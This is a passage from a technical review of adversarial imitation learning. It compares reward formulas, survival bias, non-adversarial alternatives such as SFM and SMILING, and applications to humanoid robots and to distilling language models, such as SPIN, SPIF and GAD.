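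Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, GAIL's formula failed completely without the correction. DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

### What the benchmark scores measure

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of ½, so the learner received a reward of 0.693 at every step and no information about the expert. On the hopper, where a fall ends the run, the learner still scored around 1,000. That is about a third of the expert's score and more than cloning achieved with demonstrations.

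Orsini and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In five of their ten combinations of task and dataset (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and turning a pen), runs can end early and longer runs usually mean better performance. Adding the absorbing state removed the large advantage that −log(1 − D) had over the other formulas on these tasks.

Some of GAIL's lead over cloning on the hopper, Ant and Humanoid in 2016 may therefore have come from a reward that favoured staying upright. This probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since GAIL matched the expert on the hopper and the constant reward got only a third of the way to that level. Comparisons between GAIL and GAIfO are less affected when both use the same reward formula. HalfCheetah avoids the problem because its runs don't end early, and many newer studies avoid it by giving every run the same length.

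### What mattered in half a million training runs

Orsini and colleagues also compared reward formulas. With the absorbing state in place, AIRL's formula did best on all the tasks with demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent, and log D did only slightly worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did best.

They suggest this is because the formulas minimise different divergences. AIRL's corresponds to KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), which has no upper limit. If the learner spends a tenth of its time in states where the expert spends a thousandth, those states add 0.46 to this divergence. They add 1.15 if the expert spends a millionth of its time there, and if it never visits them, the divergence is infinite. GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence, as usually defined, never exceeds log 2, about 0.693 (or twice that without the factor of one half). A learner often can't match human data exactly, for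 instance because the person worked at a different speed, so a limited penalty for each mismatch may be safer.

A fourth reward formula, FAIRL's, did so badly that it was dropped after the first round of experiments. Its reward is −h × e^h, where h = log D − log(1 − D). This is 0.24 at D = 0.1 but −19.8 at D = 0.9, and values of that size probably destabilise training.

Their results on the discriminator were less expected. Researchers usually stop it from becoming too accurate with methods developed for generative adversarial networks, such as a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in its output. Spectral normalisation, which has the same aim, was the best overall. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small, did about as well as the gradient penalty, and both are routine in supervised learning.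 HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant needed none of these methods if the other settings were good. Most earlier papers had tested only on tasks this easy.

A very slow discriminator could also substitute for explicit regularisation, and its best learning rate was then 0.000001, more than a hundred times lower than the policy's. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Small comparisons are therefore risky, since a new method may win only because the chosen settings happen to suit it.

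The experiments also confirmed that reusing experience helps. Three algorithms that do so performed similarly, and all needed far less interaction with the environment than PPO. Keeping every past transition usually worked best, which suggests that the bias from old data does little harm. However, AIRL's discriminator, which includes the policy's action probabilities, did worse than an ordinary one, mainly because it worked poorly with soft actor-critic. An engineer who wants a transferable reward may therefore have to accept slower learning.

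Switching to human demonstrations changed which reward formula worked best. It also made smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation work better, probably because human data contain more quirks for a discriminator to memorise. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only two tasks, but they conclude that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones. This matters because nearly all the methods below were tested only on demonstrations from trained agents.

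### Searching for a better formula

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to search for a better reward formula, starting from the four above, written as code. In each round, GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The program trained a policy with each new formula, measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and kept the formulas that brought the two closest. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders.

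The winner, with h as before, was

0.5 × sigmoid(h) × (tanh(h) + 1)

Since sigmoid(h) is D, this simplifies to D³/(D² + (1 − D)²), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 0.25 at D = ½. It differs from GAIL's formula mainly when D is low. At h = −2, where the learner takes an action about seven times as often as the expert, GAIL still gives 18% of its reward for a perfect match, while the new formula gives less than 1% of its own. Chirra and colleagues found that nearly random behaviour produces values of h near −2, and argue that GAIL's rewards for it add noise to training.

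On the game used for the search, the formula reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL. It also did better than all four starting formulas on two other simplified games. On five simulated bodies it had a higher mean score than the others, but its median was slightly below that of AIRL's formula. Its advantage over GAIL depended on how they regularised the discriminator:

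| Regularisation | New formula | GAIL's formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

(Average over three games, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.)

Survival bias may have influenced the search, because the new formula is never negative and runs of the games could end early. Chirra and colleagues suspect that AIRL's formula and log D did badly in the games because negative rewards encouraged the learner to end them. The new formula's advantage was smaller on the simulated bodies, where every run had the same length. A search on tasks with fixed-length runs, or with an absorbing state, would show more clearly whether the curve itself is better.

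### Learning one function instead of two

*IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids the adversarial game by representing the reward and the policy with a single function Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s. For a learner that maximises return plus entropy, Q determines the policy, because π(a|s) is proportional to e^Q(s,a). Q also determines the reward, which is Q(s,a) minus the discounted value expected from the next state. The algorithm can therefore fit Q to the demonstrations with no separate discriminator.

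The method needs the expert's actions, and it can do badly when the environment is random or when Q is much more complicated than the reward. In a maze, for example, the reward may depend only on reaching the exit, while Q has to encode the way there from every square. LS-IQ, a 2023 successor by Firas Al-Hafez and colleagues, penalises the implied reward to make training more stable.

### Successor Feature Matching

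Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, return to the setup of Abbeel and Ng, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features φ(s) and the weight vector has a limited length. The reward player's best choice then has a simple formula. Its weights point from the learner's discounted feature totals to the expert's:

w = (ψ_E − ψ_π) / ‖ψ_E − ψ_π‖

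In the two-state example from the start, the features can be "upright" and "fallen". The expert's totals are then (10, 0), and the learner that lies still after a fall has totals of (5.26, 4.74). The difference is (4.74, −4.74), so the best reward is 0.71 for being upright and −0.71 for being fallen, which can be calculated directly without training a network to find it.

The learner's totals come from successor features. For each state and action, a network predicts the discounted feature totals that will follow:

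ψ(s,a) ≈ φ(s) + γψ(s',a')

This is the same kind of update that reinforcement learning uses to learn values, but with a vector of features in place of a single reward. The value of an action under any weights w is ψ(s,a)·w, so the program can recalculate all the values at once when the weights change. GAIL, by contrast, has to relearn them whenever its discriminator changes.

The method, SFM, repeats four steps:

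1. Run the policy and store the experience.
2. Update the successor features, and use them to estimate the learner's totals.
3. Calculate the weights from the formula.
4. Change the policy slightly to increase its value under those weights.

SFM also learns the features during training. The features that worked best in the experiments came from a network that predicts the next state from the current features and the action. These features depend only on the state, so SFM doesn't need the expert's actions. But it shares a weakness with discriminators that see single states. On the ring of four squares, an anticlockwise walker with a random starting square has the same feature totals as the clockwise expert, whatever the features are.

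Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, a million practice steps and ten random seeds. Every run had the same length, so survival bias could not affect the results. SFM's mean normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors'. The competitors included cloning and IQ-Learn, which both had the expert's actions, as well as GAIfO, OPOLO and an adversarial method that judged single states. With a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, SFM's results barely changed, but the adversarial methods did worse.

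SFM does not help the learner explore. Its guarantee covers only rewards that the learned features can express, and the true reward may not be one of them.

### SMILING

Image generators based on diffusion models learn from pictures with added noise. During training, a network learns to predict the noise, which is much steadier than training two networks against each other. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, apply this to imitation in a method called SMILING:

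1. Add random amounts of noise to the expert's states, and train a network to predict the noise.
2. Train a second network in the same way on the states visited by all the learner's policies so far.
3. Set the cost of a state to the first network's squared prediction error minus the second's, averaged over many noisy copies of the state.
4. Train the policy to reduce this cost, then return to step 2.

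A network predicts noise well for states like those it trained on, so the cost is low for states that are typical of the expert but unusual for the learner. In a diffusion model, predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, which is the direction in which the noisy data become more common. The method therefore compares, in effect, the two networks' scores.

Suppose the expert always runs at 2 metres per second and the learner at 1. The expert's network takes any noisy speed and treats the difference from 2 as noise, while the learner's treats the difference from 1 as noise. For a true speed v, their squared errors are (v − 2)² and (v − 1)², so the cost is

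(v − 2)² − (v − 1)² = 3 − 2v

This cost is 1 at the learner's speed, 0 at 1.5 and −1 at the expert's speed. A perfect discriminator would give the learner the same reward at every speed except exactly 2, but this cost falls steadily as the learner speeds up. It keeps falling beyond 2, to −3 at 3 metres per second, so a policy fully optimised on it would overshoot. The second network then trains on the faster runs as well, which raises the cost of going too fast.

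The theory bounds the gap between the expert and the average of all the learner's policies. Let ε be the combined error from estimating the scores and training the policy, and let σ_E² and σ_π² be the variances of the expert's and the learner's total cost over a run of H steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

√(min(σ_E², σ_π²) × ε) + εH

With costs between 0 and 1 per step, neither term grows faster than H. This holds even if the learner's policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, although ε is then larger. If either policy's results are nearly constant and the only error comes from having only N expert samples, the gap shrinks like H/N. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning with general function classes shrink only like H/√N.

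These bounds are good, but they don't show that removing the discriminator helps. The adversarial game, when solved, also has a bound linear in H, and MB-AIL, which uses an adversarial reward, later achieved a bound that depends on the variance.

The experiments isolate the change better, because Wu and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for SMILING and DAC. They compared the two on six tasks with fixed-length runs, using only the states from five demonstrations. In four of the tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk, sit, crawl or find its way between poles. SMILING did better than all the other methods on five of the six tasks, four of them by a large margin. On the sitting task, no method matched the expert, but SMILING learned fastest. On HalfCheetah's running task, DAC was ahead at first but began to oscillate after two million steps, and SMILING overtook it by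 three million. Both did better than cloning, even though cloning had the expert's actions.

### How much of the benefit comes from the adversary?

SFM and SMILING still involve a two-player game, although papers call them "non-adversarial". SFM calculates the reward player's best response instead of training a network to find it. Wu and colleagues write SMILING's objective as a two-player zero-sum game in which the second player needs only ordinary regression. In both methods, the reward changes as the learner changes, and the learner practises in the environment until its states match the expert's.

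GAIL combines practice, matching and a trained classifier, while cloning has none of them, so GAIL's success with few demonstrations doesn't show that the classifier was responsible. Without a classifier, SFM can learn from one demonstration and SMILING from five, so practice and matching probably account for most of the advantage over cloning. The theory supports this, because the bound for a solved game doesn't depend on how the second player finds its reward.

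Matching the expert's distribution of behaviour seems to need a reward that depends on how the learner behaves. *NEAR* trains a network on noisy versions of the expert's transitions before the policy starts learning. The resulting reward is high for transitions that are common in the expert's data and doesn't depend on how the learner behaves. If the expert chooses between two actions in a one-state problem with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a learner that maximised such a reward would always take the first. This matters less for a repetitive motion like walking, where producing typical movements may be enough.

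Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues matched state transitions without a discriminator in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022), two years before SFM. Their method, SOIL-TDM, learns separate models of the expert's transitions, the environment's dynamics and the action behind each transition. Together, they estimate the KL divergence between the learner's state sequences and the expert's. An engineer can use this estimate to choose the best policy from a training run without knowing the true reward. A discriminator provides no such measure, because 50% accuracy can mean either an excellent learner or a poor discriminator.

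### The case for keeping a discriminator

A classifier has an easier job than a model of the expert's whole distribution. It only has to find some difference between two sets of data, which may require fewer demonstrations. *NEAR* provides some evidence for this in its comparison with AMP on a simulated humanoid, over five training runs each:

| Motion and number of recordings | Pose error, *NEAR* | Pose error, AMP |
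|---|---|---|
| Walking, 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running, 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Crane pose, 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk, 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick, 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

AMP and *NEAR* were about equally accurate with many recordings, but AMP was clearly more accurate with only one. *NEAR*'s motions were often smoother, though not on the spin kick.

Adversarial methods have also improved. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first use a small set of random movements to learn which states are easy to reach from one another. They then play the imitation game with a Wasserstein distance based on that knowledge, and reach expert-level performance on several simulated bodies from one or a few demonstrations that don't include actions. Learning from a single recording is therefore not unique to methods without a discriminator.

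A discriminator also takes little compute to run. To score one state, SMILING averages over 500 noisy copies and evaluates two networks on each, so it needs about a thousand evaluations where an ordinary discriminator needs one. Discriminators are easy to adapt because an engineer can hide some inputs, reweight the demonstrations or add a task reward without deriving a new algorithm. Chirra and colleagues describe IQ-Learn and a similar method as less flexible in this way and as having mixed results in practice. In October 2026, Zhu and Wang still chose a discriminator to train a large robot policy from single frames of joint positions.

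For a new project in simulation with few demonstrations and no recorded actions, SFM and SMILING are now worth trying alongside a well-regularised discriminator. However, their demonstrations all came from trained agents. The best settings for adversarial imitation changed when Orsini and colleagues switched to human data, so the results for SFM and SMILING may change too.

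## Where is the method used, and do its advantages show there?

Two notable recent uses of adversarial imitation are making legged robots move naturally while they do a useful task and training a language model to write like a stronger one. Both combine the discriminator with other techniques, so a robust result doesn't by itself show that the discriminator helped.

### A style reward beside a task reward

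A humanoid that has to walk to a target needs more than a recording of somebody walking, because the recording doesn't contain the target. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, therefore split the reward into two parts:

r = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The engineer writes the task reward, which might measure progress towards the target. The style reward comes from a discriminator that compares the learner's transitions with motion recordings. Peng and colleagues call this discriminator an adversarial motion prior. Its inputs describe the joints, hands, feet and pelvis, but not the task or the actions.

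The discriminator learns by least squares to output a score D of +1 for the recordings and −1 for the learner, and the style reward is

max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

In the one-state example, with frequencies of (0.8, 0.2) for the expert and (0.5, 0.5) for the learner, the best discriminator gives style rewards of 0.85 and 0.49. If the learner matches the expert, D is 0 and the reward is 0.75 everywhere. GAIL's reward also becomes constant in that case. But the task reward usually keeps the learner from matching the expert exactly, so the guarantees for a solved imitation game no longer apply directly.

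The combination worked well in simulation. A humanoid trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running from eight people learned to change gait to match the requested speed, and earned 0.90 of the maximum task reward. It earned 0.46 with only walking data and 0.63 with only running data, so a narrow set of recordings can limit performance. After Peng and colleagues added recordings of people getting up, the humanoid also learned to recover from falls. It tucked into a roll when it fell forwards, although none of the recordings contained a roll.

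When copying a single recording, AMP had a larger error on 18 of 20 motions than a method that follows the recording pose by pose. The AMP humanoid learned to shuffle forwards without falling instead of doing a front flip. Survival bias may have contributed, because the style reward is never negative and a fall usually ended the run. Rolling also failed when the discriminator received poses without speeds, although two consecutive poses should in principle reveal the speed.

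### On physical robots

*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) uses motion priors to train humanoids for difficult terrain and tests the policies on hardware without retraining them. Its discriminator judges short sequences of states, which contain more information about movement than single transitions. Walking and running still needed separate policies, because training them together produced fast walking with long strides.

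*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) trains a single policy for walking, running and recovery. The method switches between motion priors during training according to the robot's state and command. The robot doesn't need the priors after training.

It is less clear that the adversarial part makes these systems robust. *DAMP* (2026) credits it with more varied motion and more stable training, but Peng and colleagues found that a policy given many different recordings tends to copy only a few of them. The method in *DAMP* also cleans up noisy estimates of the robot's state, which could make a policy robust without a discriminator.

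*HuMBLE* (2026) avoids adversarial training because of its instability. It uses full-body reference motions during training to produce a compact policy that walks without them, and Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 robot demonstrated the result live on stage. Human-like walking on a real humanoid therefore doesn't require a discriminator. But a stage demonstration gives no success rate, so Takebayashi and colleagues' 40 trials per method on a four-legged robot are more informative about robustness.

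### The discriminator and randomised simulation

Engineers usually vary the friction and masses in a simulator, and push the robot during training, so that its policy can cope with the real world. This is called domain randomisation, and it could explain much of the robustness of these systems. When Lee and colleagues tested ADP, whose discriminator judges physical quantities such as contact forces, they gave all four methods in their simulated comparison the same randomisation and training pushes. In the main test, they suddenly changed the robot's velocity by 3 metres per second.

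| Method | Success in the main test | Strongest push with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 1.5 m/s |
| Fixed reward for similar physical quantities | 14.1% | 2.0 m/s |
| AMP, discriminator on body poses | 73.4% | 3.0 m/s |
| ADP, discriminator on physical quantities | 91.4% | 3.5 m/s |

(Push strengths converted from the reported impulses.)

Randomised simulation was enough for moderate pushes, but the discriminators helped a great deal with strong ones. The second and fourth methods used the same reference data and features, so the data alone don't explain ADP's success. But the fixed reward was a weak baseline, because it shrinks exponentially with the squared distance from typical reference motions and so is almost flat once a push has thrown the robot far from them. A better fixed reward, or a method such as SFM, might have done much better.

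ADP's lead over AMP in push strength is only one test increment, 0.5 metres per second. The figures for AMP also conflict, because they give its survival rate for pushes of 3.0 metres per second as both 80% and 73.4%. The difference in success rates is better evidence, but it depended on careful tuning. ADP's discriminator judged windows of eight time steps. Success fell to 49.2% with four steps and 33.6% with 16, both well below AMP. Removing the signal for whether each foot touches the ground lowered success to 30.5%.

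Lee and colleagues trained every method with randomisation, so their experiment can't show how much randomisation contributed or whether a discriminator would help without it. They ran demonstrations on a real Unitree G1 humanoid but didn't measure success rates.

### Planning with the learned reward

Han and colleagues report clearer numbers from hardware, using a small car trained from one recording. Their method, model predictive adversarial imitation learning, uses a planner instead of a policy network. The planner scores short action sequences with the discriminator's reward, plus a learned estimate of the rewards after the plan ends. It shifts its samples towards the best sequences, carries out the first action and plans again.

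Training took place in simulation, and the car then drove on a real track without further learning. The comparison included a planner that used the reward GAIL had learned.

| Method | Average distance from the expert's path | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| GAIL's reward, planner added afterwards | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| Planner during training and driving | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

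(Best five laps. The expert averaged 1.0 m/s.)

All three methods had a discriminator that judged transitions, so the discriminator can't explain the differences between them. Adding a planner to GAIL's reward reduced the average error by a third, although it needed tuning by hand. Including the planner in training then halved the error. That step also replaced the reward log D with AIRL's formula, which may explain part of the gain.

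Han and colleagues tested robustness more directly in simulation. The four demonstrations started within a metre of one point, but the test placed the car anywhere in a 40-metre square. The planner reached the goal from many more positions than GAIL's policy, although it planned no more than three metres ahead. It kept an advantage even when it learned its own model of the car. With many GAIL and cloned policies, the car stayed near its starting position, often just because it had started facing away from the goal.

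*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplements the discriminator in another way. It trains a large teacher network on the demonstrations and a small student policy to control the robot. The teacher scores the student's state-action pairs and suggests an expert-like action in each state the student visits. On six robot benchmarks, the method beat strong alternatives and was much more robust to noisy or scarce demonstrations. Neither the scores nor the suggestions alone worked as well, so this robustness doesn't come from the adversarial reward alone. The method also needs demonstrations that include the expert's actions.

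### Text contains its actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old state with that token added. If the text changes from "The robot" to "The robot fell", the action was "fell".

When a language model writes text, each transition reveals the action because the action is the token added. The inverse dynamics disagreement, which measures what a transition discriminator misses, is therefore zero, and D(s,s') and D(s,a) have the same information. Even a single state contains every token the model has written so far. Text has no equivalent of tensing muscles, where a different action uses more energy but produces the same movement.

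The dynamics don't change either, because adding a token to a text has the same effect whichever model chose it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies further by treating a complete answer as one action, so each prompt becomes a separate one-step problem.

A student model often lacks the teacher's probabilities. The text shows that the teacher wrote "fell", but not whether "slipped" was almost as likely.

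### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN, a method from 2024, improves a language model using a dataset of good answers. In each round, the current model π_k answers the dataset's prompts. A new model π then learns to make the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_k(y|x)) higher when y is the dataset's answer to prompt x than when y is π_k's answer. This is called self-play because the model is trained against its own earlier version.

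SPIN has no separate discriminator, but Li and colleagues show that it contains one implicitly. Suppose one player chooses a reward r that separates the dataset's answers from the model's, and the other maximises that reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_k. The best new policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_k(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

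The constant cancels when the program compares two answers to the same prompt, so the policy's log-ratio can serve as the reward, and one network is both policy and reward model. For example, if the old model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and the new model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the implied rewards differ by β log 4. Once the model matches the dataset's distribution, the best next model is identical to it, so the log-ratio is zero for every answer.

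As in GAIL, the regulariser determines which divergence the game minimises. Li and colleagues use this to design SPIF, which penalises the squared reward and so keeps the best reward within fixed limits. They prove that the average policy approaches a solution at a rate of 1/√K over K rounds, if the policy and reward classes contain the right answers. The theorem has little bearing on their main experiments, which ran only three rounds and used the latest model rather than the average policy. The bound is also tighter for smaller rewards, but this is partly because halving every reward halves the measured gap without improving the policy.

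The next table averages their results on four multiple-choice benchmarks after three rounds. Supervised fine-tuning is the language-model version of behavioural cloning.

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN did no better than cloning overall, while SPIF gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Li and colleagues argue that limited rewards should help when some of the dataset's answers are no better than the model's own. That would make the method more robust to poor demonstrations, but the main experiments don't vary the quality of the data.

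### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. When only the teacher's answers are available, the usual method is to fine-tune the student on them, which *SODA* (2026) describes as simple and stable. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a discriminator and calls the result generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator reads a prompt with a complete answer and learns to score the teacher's answer higher than the student's. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

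With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD raised a seven-billion-parameter student's score on familiar kinds of prompts to 50.8, compared with 49.2 for cloning. On three other sets of prompts, which test robustness to new prompts, cloning left the average at 48.3, while GAD raised it to 50.0. However, GPT-4o judged the answers, and GAD's were noticeably longer. If GPT-4o scores longer answers higher, the results would exaggerate GAD's gain.

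In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three other judges. The scores are averages over four sets of prompts, and a score of 50 means the answers were rated equal to the reference answers.

| Student and judge | Before | Cloning | GAD | GAD with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judged by Qwen2.5 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
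| Qwen, judged by Qwen3.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Gemma | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen2.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen3.5 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, judged by Gemma | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD beat cloning every time, but only by 0.1 to 2.4 points. The last column shows Ma and colleagues' proposed method, which fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent training steps. It added another one to two points and made the discriminator's accuracy steadier.

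Stored answers can also bias the reward, as old experience does in DAC, but this bias is probably small because the store covers only about 16 training steps.

GAD also needs a good starting point. Ye and colleagues first train the student to clone the teacher's answers, and train the discriminator alongside it. When they skipped this initial training for the discriminator only, the final score was 49.0, slightly worse than cloning alone. This fits the analysis by Xu and colleagues, in which a good initial policy is not enough if the initial reward is poor.

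A discriminator that reads finished text has a clear advantage when two models divide text into tokens differently, because it can still compare their output. One model might write "walking" as a single token and the other as "walk" and "ing", so their actions don't correspond. Ye and colleagues tested this case with a Qwen teacher and two Llama students, and GAD beat cloning in seven of eight comparisons.

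Ye and colleagues also present GAD as a remedy for the mismatch between training, where the student continues the teacher's text, and use, where it continues its own. But a score for the finished answer doesn't measure whether errors accumulate more slowly. Foster and colleagues' analysis suggests that cloning may suffer less from accumulating errors than the older theory implies.

### Can the reward be used again?

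Ye and colleagues tested whether a discriminator could serve as a fixed reward. They trained it to tell the teacher's answers from those of a cloned student, froze it, and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. GAD, which keeps updating its discriminator, stayed stable for thousands of steps.

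The formula for the best score helps explain the failure. Ma and colleagues prove that this score is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for an answer to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. A frozen discriminator therefore keeps comparing the teacher with an old version of the student. It may also give high scores to strange answers that neither of them wrote, because it was never trained on such answers.

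Nobody has shown that a motion prior avoids this problem. Peng and colleagues suggest that one prior could serve several tasks, since its inputs contain nothing about the task, but they trained a new one for every policy. They also warn that a prior trained against a learner doing one task may become tied to that task. Han and colleagues' planner keeps using its reward after training, and from unfamiliar starting positions, but for the same goal and kind of car.
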